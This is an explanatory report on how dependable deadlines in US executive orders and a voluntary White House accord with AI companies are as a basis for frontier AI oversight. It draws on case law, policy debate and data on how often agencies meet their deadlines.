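# How reliable are deadlines in executive orders as a basis for AI oversight?

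## What a deadline in an executive order is, and whom it binds

An executive order is a written directive from the President to federal agencies. President Biden used one in October 2023 to set federal policy on AI safety; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and has since issued orders of his own. Much of the text of these orders consists of dated tasks, which are instructions for a named official to write a plan, publish guidance or set up a programme within a set period, such as 30, 60 or 180 days. In September 2026 the White House added a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, and in December the companies accepted dates for that as well. The orders and the accord make up a large part of the federal effort to oversee frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

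How reliable a deadline is depends on who set it and for whom. Congress or the President can set one for an agency, and the government can agree on one with a company. The wording may be the same in all three cases ("by 31 December", "within 60 days"), but the consequences of missing the deadline differ.

### Dates that Congress sets for agencies

A statutory deadline is a date in a law by which an agency must act. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write regulations on how telephone networks connect to one another.

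The agency often has to issue a binding rule by the deadline, meaning a regulation with the force of law. People who break one can face enforcement and in some cases criminal sanctions, as Government Executive's *Sometimes, Executive Orders Are No More Powerful Than Tweets* (2019) explains. In other cases the agency only has to issue guidance, which explains or recommends conduct without the force of law. An agency can write guidance fairly quickly, but a binding rule normally has to go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and responds to them before making the rule final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, the average rulemaking takes between one and two years, and many statutory deadlines are about that long.

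If the agency misses the deadline, people harmed as a result can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Section 706(1) directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The main limits on that remedy come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group had sued the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land in Utah, for letting off-road vehicles damage areas that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The justices unanimously rejected the suit. Justice Scalia wrote that a plaintiff can use section 706(1) only where the agency has failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take". The Bureau had a mandatory duty not to impair the land, but it could choose how to fulfil that duty, so a court had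 no particular act to order. The group also lost its claim based on the Bureau's own land use plans, because a court cannot enforce an agency's statement of what it will do if it has the money and nothing more pressing comes up. Scalia contrasted this with the FCC's six-month duty, where a court could have ordered the FCC to issue its regulations promptly but could not have dictated their content.

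Judges look closely at what the law requires an agency to do. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began a review of its environmental procedures, then left it idle for more than six years. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zinke*, the court declined to intervene because the relevant law required the department to review its procedures but did not plainly require it to finish. The choice of verb also matters in AI policy, where officials often have to "review", "coordinate" or "prioritise" something by a date.

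Where an agency has a duty to act but no date, most courts judge the delay by six considerations that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set out in 1984 in *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*. Lawyers call them the TRAC factors:

- A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
- If Congress has given a timetable in the statute, that timetable can supply the content of the rule.
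- Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider how hurrying this action would affect the agency's other priorities.
- The court should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The court need not find any impropriety behind the delay in order to call it unreasonable.

The factors have no fixed weights, and outcomes are hard to predict. In the TRAC case, the judges let a five-year delay stand, mostly because the FCC assured them it was now moving quickly. In another case, the court found three years too long because the missing rule concerned workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a dangerous chemical. It ordered a proposed rule within 30 days. One survey of decisions, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that courts often stop tolerating delay after two or three years. AI companies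 release new frontier models every few months, so a court order after that long would come several model generations late.

Judges also disagree about how much a missed statutory deadline strengthens the case for a court order. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, the Interior Department had missed its deadline for designating the habitat of an endangered fish, the Rio Grande silvery minnow, and blamed a backlog from a spending moratorium imposed by Congress. The Tenth Circuit held that a court must still order the agency to act, because the APA uses the word "shall", and "shall means shall". The Ninth Circuit agrees, but the D.C. Circuit still weighs the TRAC factors. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, the Food and Drug Administration conceded that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for processing generic drug applications. The court refused to order anything, because helping one applicant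 would only have delayed the others.

Lawyers still disagree about how courts should enforce statutory deadlines. Sylvester (2024) urges courts to enforce them strictly, as a matter of congressional oversight. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the TRAC factors malleable and increasingly ineffective, and propose a more structured test. In February 2026, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to consider dropping the factors in favour of the APA's text (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

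The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013) points out that a late rule keeps the force of law and that a court cannot dictate a rule's content, so even a plaintiff who wins gets little more than another deadline. Congress can hold hearings, cut or raise the agency's budget, or write into the law a default penalty that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. These remedies are slow and uncertain, but they give litigants and legislators, who are outside the executive branch, some leverage over the agency.

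### Dates that the President sets for agencies

No statute or clause of the Constitution defines an executive order, but lawyers widely accept that the President may issue one. Richards (2021) wrote in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A presidential memorandum is much the same instruction, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sees no substantive difference in legal effect between the two. The practical differences are that the government must publish most executive orders in its official journal, the Federal Register, and that some administrations have reserved memoranda for directives of limited duration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives*.

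Presidents generally address executive orders to officials, and the orders affect private companies only indirectly, through what those officials do. President Trump's AI order of January 2025 is typical. It gave three White House advisers 180 days to produce an action plan and the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

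Enforcing these deadlines is up to the President, who can press the officials concerned, overrule them or, in most cases, dismiss them. If the President does not care about a deadline, nothing happens when it passes. The White House can set a new one or quietly drop the task, and a later President can revoke the whole order with a signature.

Outsiders have so little say because each of the standard clauses at the end of the order takes some of it away. The clauses are worded identically in the January 2025 order and in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 order that sets 30- and 60-day tasks on frontier models and cyber defence.

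The opening clause provides that nothing in the order will "impair or otherwise affect" the authority the law gives an agency or its head. A decision that Congress has assigned to the Secretary of Commerce, for example, stays with the Secretary. An accompanying line protects the budget director's role in budgets and legislation, so an order can assign a task without committing the White House to ask Congress for the money to carry it out.

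Officials must implement the order "consistent with applicable law". The President cannot use a 60-day deadline to give an agency a power over AI companies that Congress never gave it, or to excuse it from notice and comment. Few agencies could finish a binding rule in that time, which partly explains why short presidential deadlines so often call for plans, reports and guidance. The same legal limit applied when President Trump set out to undo the work done under the 2023 order. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind that work where the law allowed, and otherwise to propose doing so.

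The order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress controls federal spending, so an agency with no money for a task has an excuse under the order itself. Congress sometimes withholds money to block part of an order. Richards notes that a 2009 spending law barred agencies from using funds to carry out one provision of an order by President George W. Bush on how agencies make rules. The clause also makes a presidential deadline closely resemble the land use plans in *Norton*, which the Bureau intended to follow if it had the funds.

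The last clause matters most in court. Under it, the order gives nobody a "right or benefit" that they could ask a court to enforce against the government or its officials. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit applied a similar clause in *Mark Moyar v. DOD* (2024). Moyar, a former official at the US Agency for International Development, wanted the records behind decisions on his security clearances. He sued to enforce a 1995 executive order that entitled people who were refused a clearance to see such records. The judges held that he could not enforce the order because it had this kind of clause and concerned only the internal management of the executive branch. They quoted an earlier ruling that an executive order "is not 'law'" in the sense of the Constitution or the APA. The judgment is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but it rests on published decisions from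 1993 and 2023.

This is consistent with the usual description of a valid executive order as having the force of law, which Richards also gives. Officials must follow the order because the President is their superior, but it gives outsiders no basis to sue.

A presidential instruction can still become enforceable if an agency turns it into a binding rule with duties of its own, though guidance would not normally be enough. The judges sent Moyar's case back because the Defense Department had written its own directives on clearances, and those might give him a right that the order did not. The Supreme Court in *Norton* likewise counted agency regulations with the force of law among the things that can oblige an agency to act.

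People who object to an executive order have generally waited for an agency to act on it and then challenged that action under the APA, as *Reviewing Presidential Orders* describes. The APA sometimes overlaps with an order's requirements. Sirkovich's *Judicial Review of Agency Noncompliance with Presidential Administrative Orders* gives the example of President Biden's order on regulatory review, which gave nobody a right to sue over poorly reasoned rules, although the APA imposes similar requirements on agencies and courts do enforce those. Challengers can use the APA when an agency has done the wrong thing, but when it has simply missed the President's deadline, there is usually no action to challenge. The President's own conduct is not reviewable under the APA.

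### Dates that companies accept

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

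The White House first published deadlines for the accord on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledge on board committees is weaker than the others. In the White House wording that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept its word.

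Section 706(1) does not help here because it covers agencies, not companies. A company does not break the law simply by missing a voluntary date, but it risks embarrassment and annoying an administration that has other ways to apply pressure. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) describes how the second Trump administration has used conditions on federal money and contracts to change private conduct without new legislation. For instance, the administration has required recipients of federal funds to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and has cut law firms off from government contracts or threatened to do so. A company that sells to the government has reason to take such pressure seriously. But officials decide when to apply it, and its use has already prompted scores of lawsuits, so it is hard to rely on for enforcing a safety date.

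An executive order can also set a deadline for creating a voluntary arrangement. A June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for early government access to powerful models, but companies may decline to use it. The deadline binds only the agencies writing the framework.

### What it would mean for such a date to be reliable

To oversee frontier models, officials need to know what a developer is building, what its models can do, and what has gone wrong. Someone competent has to test a model before its release, while there is still time to change it, and someone needs the power to act on the results, for example by demanding a fix or holding up the release. Companies can volunteer information and access for testing, but holding up a release against a company's wishes requires a statute, or a binding rule that an agency makes under one.

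The dated tasks in executive orders and the pledges in the accord are both executive commitments. These are promises to act that the executive branch makes, or that companies make at its request, without a new law. Four tests show how reliable they are.

The on-time rate is the share of tasks completed by their deadline, out of all tasks whose deadline has passed. A task finished a week late counts as a miss. Some tasks are hard to score. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much less clear what counts as having "prioritised" the defence of a computer network within 30 days.

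An agency can meet its deadline and still publish a document its readers can't use. A method for testing models, for example, is useful only if it can find the dangerous abilities it is meant to find.

An executive order stays in force until a President revokes it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Oversight also depends on whether what the order produced, such as an office, guidance or a testing arrangement, survives. A binding rule is harder to remove than guidance because the agency must normally go through notice and comment again to repeal it.

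Whether a deadline changes what a company does depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company was already planning to hire an auditor, the hiring is no evidence that the deadline worked. Hiring an auditor also doesn't achieve much by itself, so the change to look for is in how the company builds, tests and releases its models.

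## Four views on governing frontier AI by executive action

The current dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden software vulnerabilities without human help. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly worked on removing obstacles to AI development. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then raised the idea of licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS. The Hoover Institution reports that President Trump withdrew one draft order, which he said "could've been a blocker" to AI development.

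On 2 June the president signed a milder executive order. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Some people want executive action to remain the main instrument of AI oversight. Others think only legislation is adequate, or see executive orders as an interim step toward a law. A few writers want no advance control of AI, whether by executive action or by law.

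### Executive action as the main instrument

An executive order takes effect when the President signs it, and its first tasks can fall due within weeks. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from several experts on the June order. One of them, Raul Brens Jr., counted roughly two months between the Mythos announcement and the government's effort at a unified response. The access framework was due about two months after that, whereas a binding rule would normally have taken much longer.

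Orders are also easy to revise. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the signed version cut this to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls that probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. If Congress had written 90 days into a law, it would have had to pass another law to shorten the period. In the order, as quoted in Grant's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, President Trump promises to keep working with industry "as these capabilities evolve".

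Vice President Vance applied similar reasoning to AI regulation in general on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and if that fails, "build it out from there". He meant competition between companies and product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that he accepted that careful regulation can make people safer but feared that a "massive new regulatory regime" could make the problem worse.

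A dated order also gives agencies work they might otherwise leave to one another. Several federal bodies have some claim on AI security, and the June order tells each what to do. For instance, the National Security Agency (NSA) builds the classified tests, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on AI, sees two benefits in the process for releasing models. Developers learn what the government expects, so they can follow a set procedure instead of inventing their own, as Anthropic did for Mythos. Federal agencies get time to protect their own systems and critical infrastructure before a powerful model comes out.

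The White House focuses mostly on companies in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It contrasts President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand with American industry", and argues that because American companies lead the world in AI, the government should be their partner and should not stifle them.

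Kit Conklin, another expert in the collection, compares the government to the US Federal Reserve, which has to consider both prices and employment. The government has to protect national security while keeping the country ahead of China on AI. He thinks a voluntary framework with classified tests and protection for trade secrets does this far better than licensing, which would slow American companies. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* also prefers the order to proposals that would turn frontier AI into "a licensed industry".

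Vance is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, and calls their requests "a bit of a Trojan horse" in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not explain what he thought they stood to gain, but the usual suspicion is that established firms like rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Rugaber and colleagues report that President Trump trusted in what he called "tremendous self-policing" by the companies and promised never to stifle the technology.

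Some Democrats also support executive action on AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, described the June order as "a rehash of proposals" from President Biden's 2023 order and from bills in Congress. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the administration had to redo work it had "hastily dismantled". In his view the earlier work was worth keeping, but the main argument against relying on orders is that a new President can discard them so easily, as happened here.

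The administration does not rule out legislation. Vance said in mid-September that he would ideally like Congress and the White House to agree on any regulation, "so that we actually are able to make it stick". The accord also leaves room for later laws. The administration argues that oversight should rely mainly on executive action and voluntary agreements for now, and that Congress should add to them only where experience shows a need.

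### Only legislation

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its new Fable 5 model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Much of the recent case for legislation draws on this episode.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", whereas a law would bind the next administration as well as this one.

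Critics also object that companies and the public don't know the rules. Commerce settled the Fable 5 dispute in private, which left the next company with no clear guidance. The Atlantic Council article accepts that some technical details of the government's tests may have to stay classified, but argues that the criteria that expose a company to restrictions should be public, because "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". The administration reportedly finished the access framework in early August and chose not to publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

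Commerce can send a company a letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without notice and comment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found it at least plausible that this power covered the shutdown. But the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and using a model remotely may not count as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process".

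Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials lack both a trusted procedure for testing models and proportionate remedies when a test finds a problem. As a result, they fall back on blunt tools such as emergency export controls and private pressure.

Adam Conner is mainly concerned about how much power executive action gives the President. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that the President now effectively decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Congress never explicitly granted that authority, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Companies can decline to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should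 Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the result as a de facto approval regime.

Conner gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. Because the process is secret, the public might never find out.

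Rozenshtein writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may have to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict models. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before the Commerce letter, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These critics disagree with the White House about who should define that power and who should be able to check its use.

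The Atlantic Council article has fairly detailed proposals for such a law:

- The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would review models, and the department's export control bureau could restrict one only on CAISI's written finding.
- Before suspending a model in public use, the executive branch would have to set out in writing that the model was causing broad, ongoing harm.
- Congressional committees would receive that finding within 48 hours.
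- An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Conner would add court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the President. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems and would require developers to take part.

A law would give companies a clear standard that they could point to and courts could enforce, which an executive order normally does not. Abuse would still be possible, and the Atlantic Council article concedes that a statute "cannot stop a future administration from acting differently".

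The September accord has drawn similar criticism. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

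### Executive action as a bridge to legislation

Others also want a law but think the executive branch can do useful work before Congress passes one. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June order's measures "positive steps forward" and asked Congress to make them mandatory. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren also considers the order a good start that needs stronger policy behind it.

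Congress may take years to act. In the meantime, agencies can learn how to test models, and legislators can later write into law whatever worked. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing while building much of the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need.

Supporters of this approach want its framework improved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contains the most specific repairs. In it, Mingyan Liu identifies two weaknesses. The director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The order also has no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access, so nobody can judge whether an organisation qualifies.

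Liu proposes using outside assessors for the tests, drawn from federally funded research and development centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres already work with the relevant agencies, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure facilities.

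The Atlantic Council article also calls for executive steps first, even though it regards legislation as the only durable solution. Commerce was to publish its criteria for restricting a model as part of the August framework, and Congress would then put them into law. The criteria would specify which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as a national security emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal.

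The article warns that if oversight moves from voluntary to mandatory, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI, because what they share could lead to a restriction. The thresholds for review should therefore not depend on information that companies volunteer.

DeBlanc-Knowles called the order promising but worries about its implementation. A developer might rush a model to market instead of waiting for a voluntary review, and the government can't openly share criteria that it has classified. The order also creates a second track for testing cyber abilities next to CAISI's, which may leave companies unsure which agency to deal with. Publishing the criteria would help with the secrecy, and a clearer division of work between the agencies would help with the confusion. Only a legal requirement would fully solve the problem of developers releasing models without waiting for review.

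Conner and the people who favour a bridge to legislation want much the same thing from Congress, but they disagree about the interim. Carson sees the voluntary programme as a foundation for a law, while Conner considers it already a dangerous concentration of power.

### Opposition to prior control by either route

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, advocates "permissionless innovation", according to the Improve the News Foundation's *Adam Thierer*. Under this approach, people are generally free to build and release new technology without asking first, and the law deals with harms if they occur. By that standard, a well-drafted licensing law is no better than an informal licensing system run from the White House.

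R Street's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* credits American leadership in digital technology to the "flexible, iterative, and light-touch" policies that Congress and the Clinton administration adopted in the 1990s. Supporters of the June order use similar language, but people who favor a light touch also distrust the order. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute praises the rejection of licensing but warns of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and picking trusted partners. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* describes a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and fears that open-ended orders will let officials extend their control from security to content.

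Like Conner, these writers suspect that the voluntary process is less voluntary than it looks. But they would do without the power that Conner wants to put into law with safeguards.

### The factual questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values. Conner would object to one office controlling the release of AI models even if agencies met every deadline, and a believer in permissionless innovation would object to a licensing law however well it worked. But the main views also rest on claims about how agencies, companies and Congress behave, and evidence can count against those claims.

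Conner agrees that the administration has changed what companies do, but he attributes the change to fear of punishment. A company's decision to delay a release after a government request supports the White House's case for partnership only if the company was really free to refuse.

| Question | Finding against executive action as the main instrument | Finding against relying only on legislation | Finding against executive action as a bridge |
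|---|---|---|---|
| How often do agencies meet their deadlines? | Agencies miss many of the dates that presidents set. | Agencies meet presidents' dates more often than Congress's. | Agencies miss presidents' dates even when the task is clear and funded. |
| What does a met deadline prove? | Agencies finish documents on time, but officials learn little about the models and can't act on what they learn. | Officials gain early access and get dangerous flaws fixed without a new law. | Outside assessors and published criteria make no difference to what officials find or do. |
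| Does haste lower quality? | Work done in 30 or 60 days has more errors, or agencies soon have to redo it. | Quick guidance is as sound as rules that took years. | Checks that would fix hasty work take so long that the order loses its advantage in speed. |
| How long do the results last? | New presidents revoke orders quickly, and the work stops. | Offices, tests and guidance usually survive a revocation. | Presidents usually revoke orders before Congress turns them into law. |
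| Do companies change their conduct? | Companies do only what they had already planned, or act only under threat. | Companies make costly changes under voluntary terms, without threats. | Companies use the voluntary programme as an argument against a binding law. |
| Does legislation do better? | Laws produce timely oversight that companies follow, and officials can still adapt it as models change. | Congress fails to pass a law, or agencies miss its deadlines and courts do little about it. | An executive programme takes the pressure off Congress, so a law comes later or not at all. |

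## How often agencies meet deadlines set by Congress

In the broadest available count, federal agencies met slightly fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set for their rules. Other counts are much higher or lower, partly because researchers treat late and unfinished work differently. There is also evidence that agencies finish rules with deadlines sooner than rules without them, though often late.

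### Counts across the federal government

Much of the later research builds on *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell. They took their data from the Unified Agenda, a regular government publication in which agencies list the rules they are working on. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports their main results. About 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies finished those rules an average of 386 days late. For "significant" rules, roughly those with large economic or policy effects, the average delay was 508 days.

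These averages don't show how many rules came out on time, because a few very late ones could account for much of the total delay. They also can't include rules that agencies never finished, because those rules have no completion date.

Atherley (2015) calculated on-time rates from the same publication in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute. Atherley found about 4,320 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, across 58 agencies. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684 deadlines that had enough information to score. They met 46.0% of those where Congress had ordered a specific new action and 50.6% of the rest, which were recurring reviews and procedural time limits, such as the time the Fish and Wildlife Service has to answer a petition to protect a species.

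Atherley mostly resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favor. Atherley counted a temporary rule with the force of law as a finished one. If an agency recorded only the month, Atherley assumed that it had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. The agencies supplied the due dates.

Atherley could not score about 1,600 of the deadlines, and this is the largest source of uncertainty. Many had no clear task or no completion date, and some may be rules that agencies never finished. The overall rate would be 67% if agencies had met all of these deadlines and 29% if they had met none.

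The rate also varied widely by year and agency. Agencies met more than 70% of 188 deadlines in 2000 but less than 35% of 180 in 2011, when many rules under the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms were due. Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the highest rate, at 64.5%, followed by the Interior Department at 63%. The Departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met between 39% and 41%. The government-wide rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agency will be on time.

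### How the counting changes the rate

Suppose that Congress gives an agency 100 dated tasks, and that 80 of them have fallen due by the day someone checks. The agency finished 32 of those on time and 28 late, and it hasn't finished the other 20. It also hasn't finished any of the 20 tasks that are not yet due. Depending on the method, its score can be anywhere from 32% to 75%:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
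|---|---|---|
| On-time tasks out of all tasks that are due (the on-time rate) | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| All finished tasks, including late ones, out of those that are due | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| On-time tasks out of finished tasks only | 32 of 60 | 53% |
| On-time tasks out of all tasks, including those not yet due | 32 of 100 | 32% |
| All finished tasks out of all tasks | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| All tasks that the agency hasn't missed, including those not yet due | 52 of 100 | 52% |

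Finishing overdue tasks also raises the score under the second method, but not the on-time rate. If the agency finishes ten of its overdue tasks the following month, the second method's score rises from 75% to 88%. The on-time rate stays at 40% because those tasks were still late.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required nearly 400 rules. The law firm Davis Polk kept a public tally of them. According to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011), the firm counted a rule as "missed" if it was due but not yet final on the day of the tally. When an agency finished a late rule, the firm moved it from "missed" to "met".

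Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) listed 85 of 221 past deadlines as met, or 38.5%. The firm's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) listed 107 of 279, almost the same share. The share rose to 54.6% in the *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and to 77.5% in the six-year edition of the firm's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

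Hardly any new deadlines fell due after July 2013, so agencies raised the percentage of deadlines met almost entirely by finishing overdue rules. Between July and September 2014, for example, the number of deadlines that had passed stayed at 280 while the number met rose from 153 to 165. According to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2014), regulators had issued two rules that together satisfied 12 requirements, all of them overdue.

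By July 2013 agencies had met 107 deadlines and missed 172. Only one more fell due by September 2014, so if the firm's list otherwise stayed the same, agencies met at most 108 of 280 on time, or 39%. Someone who saw only the 2016 report could easily think the on-time rate was twice as high.

Some financial regulators got much further than others with their Dodd-Frank rules. By July 2014, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission had finished 42 of its 95, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014).

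EPA's record under the Clean Air Act shows an even wider gap between finishing work and finishing it on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined three parts of the Act's 1990 amendments. GAO's *Clean Air Act* found that EPA had completed 404 of 452 required actions, or 89%, by April 2005. But EPA had missed 256 of the 338 deadlines that had passed by then, as Wu notes, so its on-time rate was 24%.

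The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposes much of what EPA does, reported even lower rates of compliance. Its report *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* covers more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and concludes that EPA missed 84% of them, by 4.3 years on average. The group's earlier study, *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence*, found that 196 of 200 rules since 1993 in three core programmes were late.

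These numbers are hard to reconcile with Atherley's 64.5% for the same agency. Atherley's figure covers only 312 deadlines, under all the laws EPA administers, and it comes from a list of rules EPA was already working on. A duty EPA had neglected altogether was probably less likely to be on that list. GAO's audit started from the requirements in the law, so it is the better guide to how EPA performed under the Clean Air Act.

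### Audits of other laws and agencies

In 1986 Congress amended the Superfund law, which governs the clean-up of contaminated land, and wrote 150 deadlines into it. EPA was responsible for 78 of them, according to GAO's *Superfund* (1988), and the rest fell to 19 other federal agencies, the states, local groups and private firms. By 15 September 1988, 62 of the deadlines had passed and 35 of those had been missed, an on-time rate of 44%. GAO found that five were missed by ten days or less and 22 by at least six months.

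Some of the work done on time was substantial. EPA met its deadline for preliminary assessments of more than 25,000 sites that might contain hazardous waste. An agency can evidently finish a large task on time if it knows how to do it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has one of the worst records. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to write 19 reports and 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued only six of the rules, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. It had finished all 19 reports, but only two on time.

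Most of the tasks that AI executive orders assign to agencies are more like NHTSA's reports to Congress than its rules. Those reports don't require notice and comment, so that procedure can't explain why they were late. GAO found that the agency followed good scheduling practice when it reviewed draft reports but not when it wrote them. Biza Repko, a GAO official, told Federal News Network that GAO had recommended proper schedules for all mandated rules and reports, and better communication with Congress about their status. She hoped this would reduce delays, but thought the communication would be useful even if it didn't.

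NHTSA has since partly caught up. The agency's own status report, NHTSA (2024), lists 38 of 57 rulemaking mandates as completed. The 57 include 11 from a 2021 infrastructure law. The other 46 come from older laws, for which GAO counted only 22 rules, so NHTSA evidently divides those laws up differently. The 38 completed mandates include some finished late, so they don't show that the agency has become more punctual.

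### The AI in Government Act

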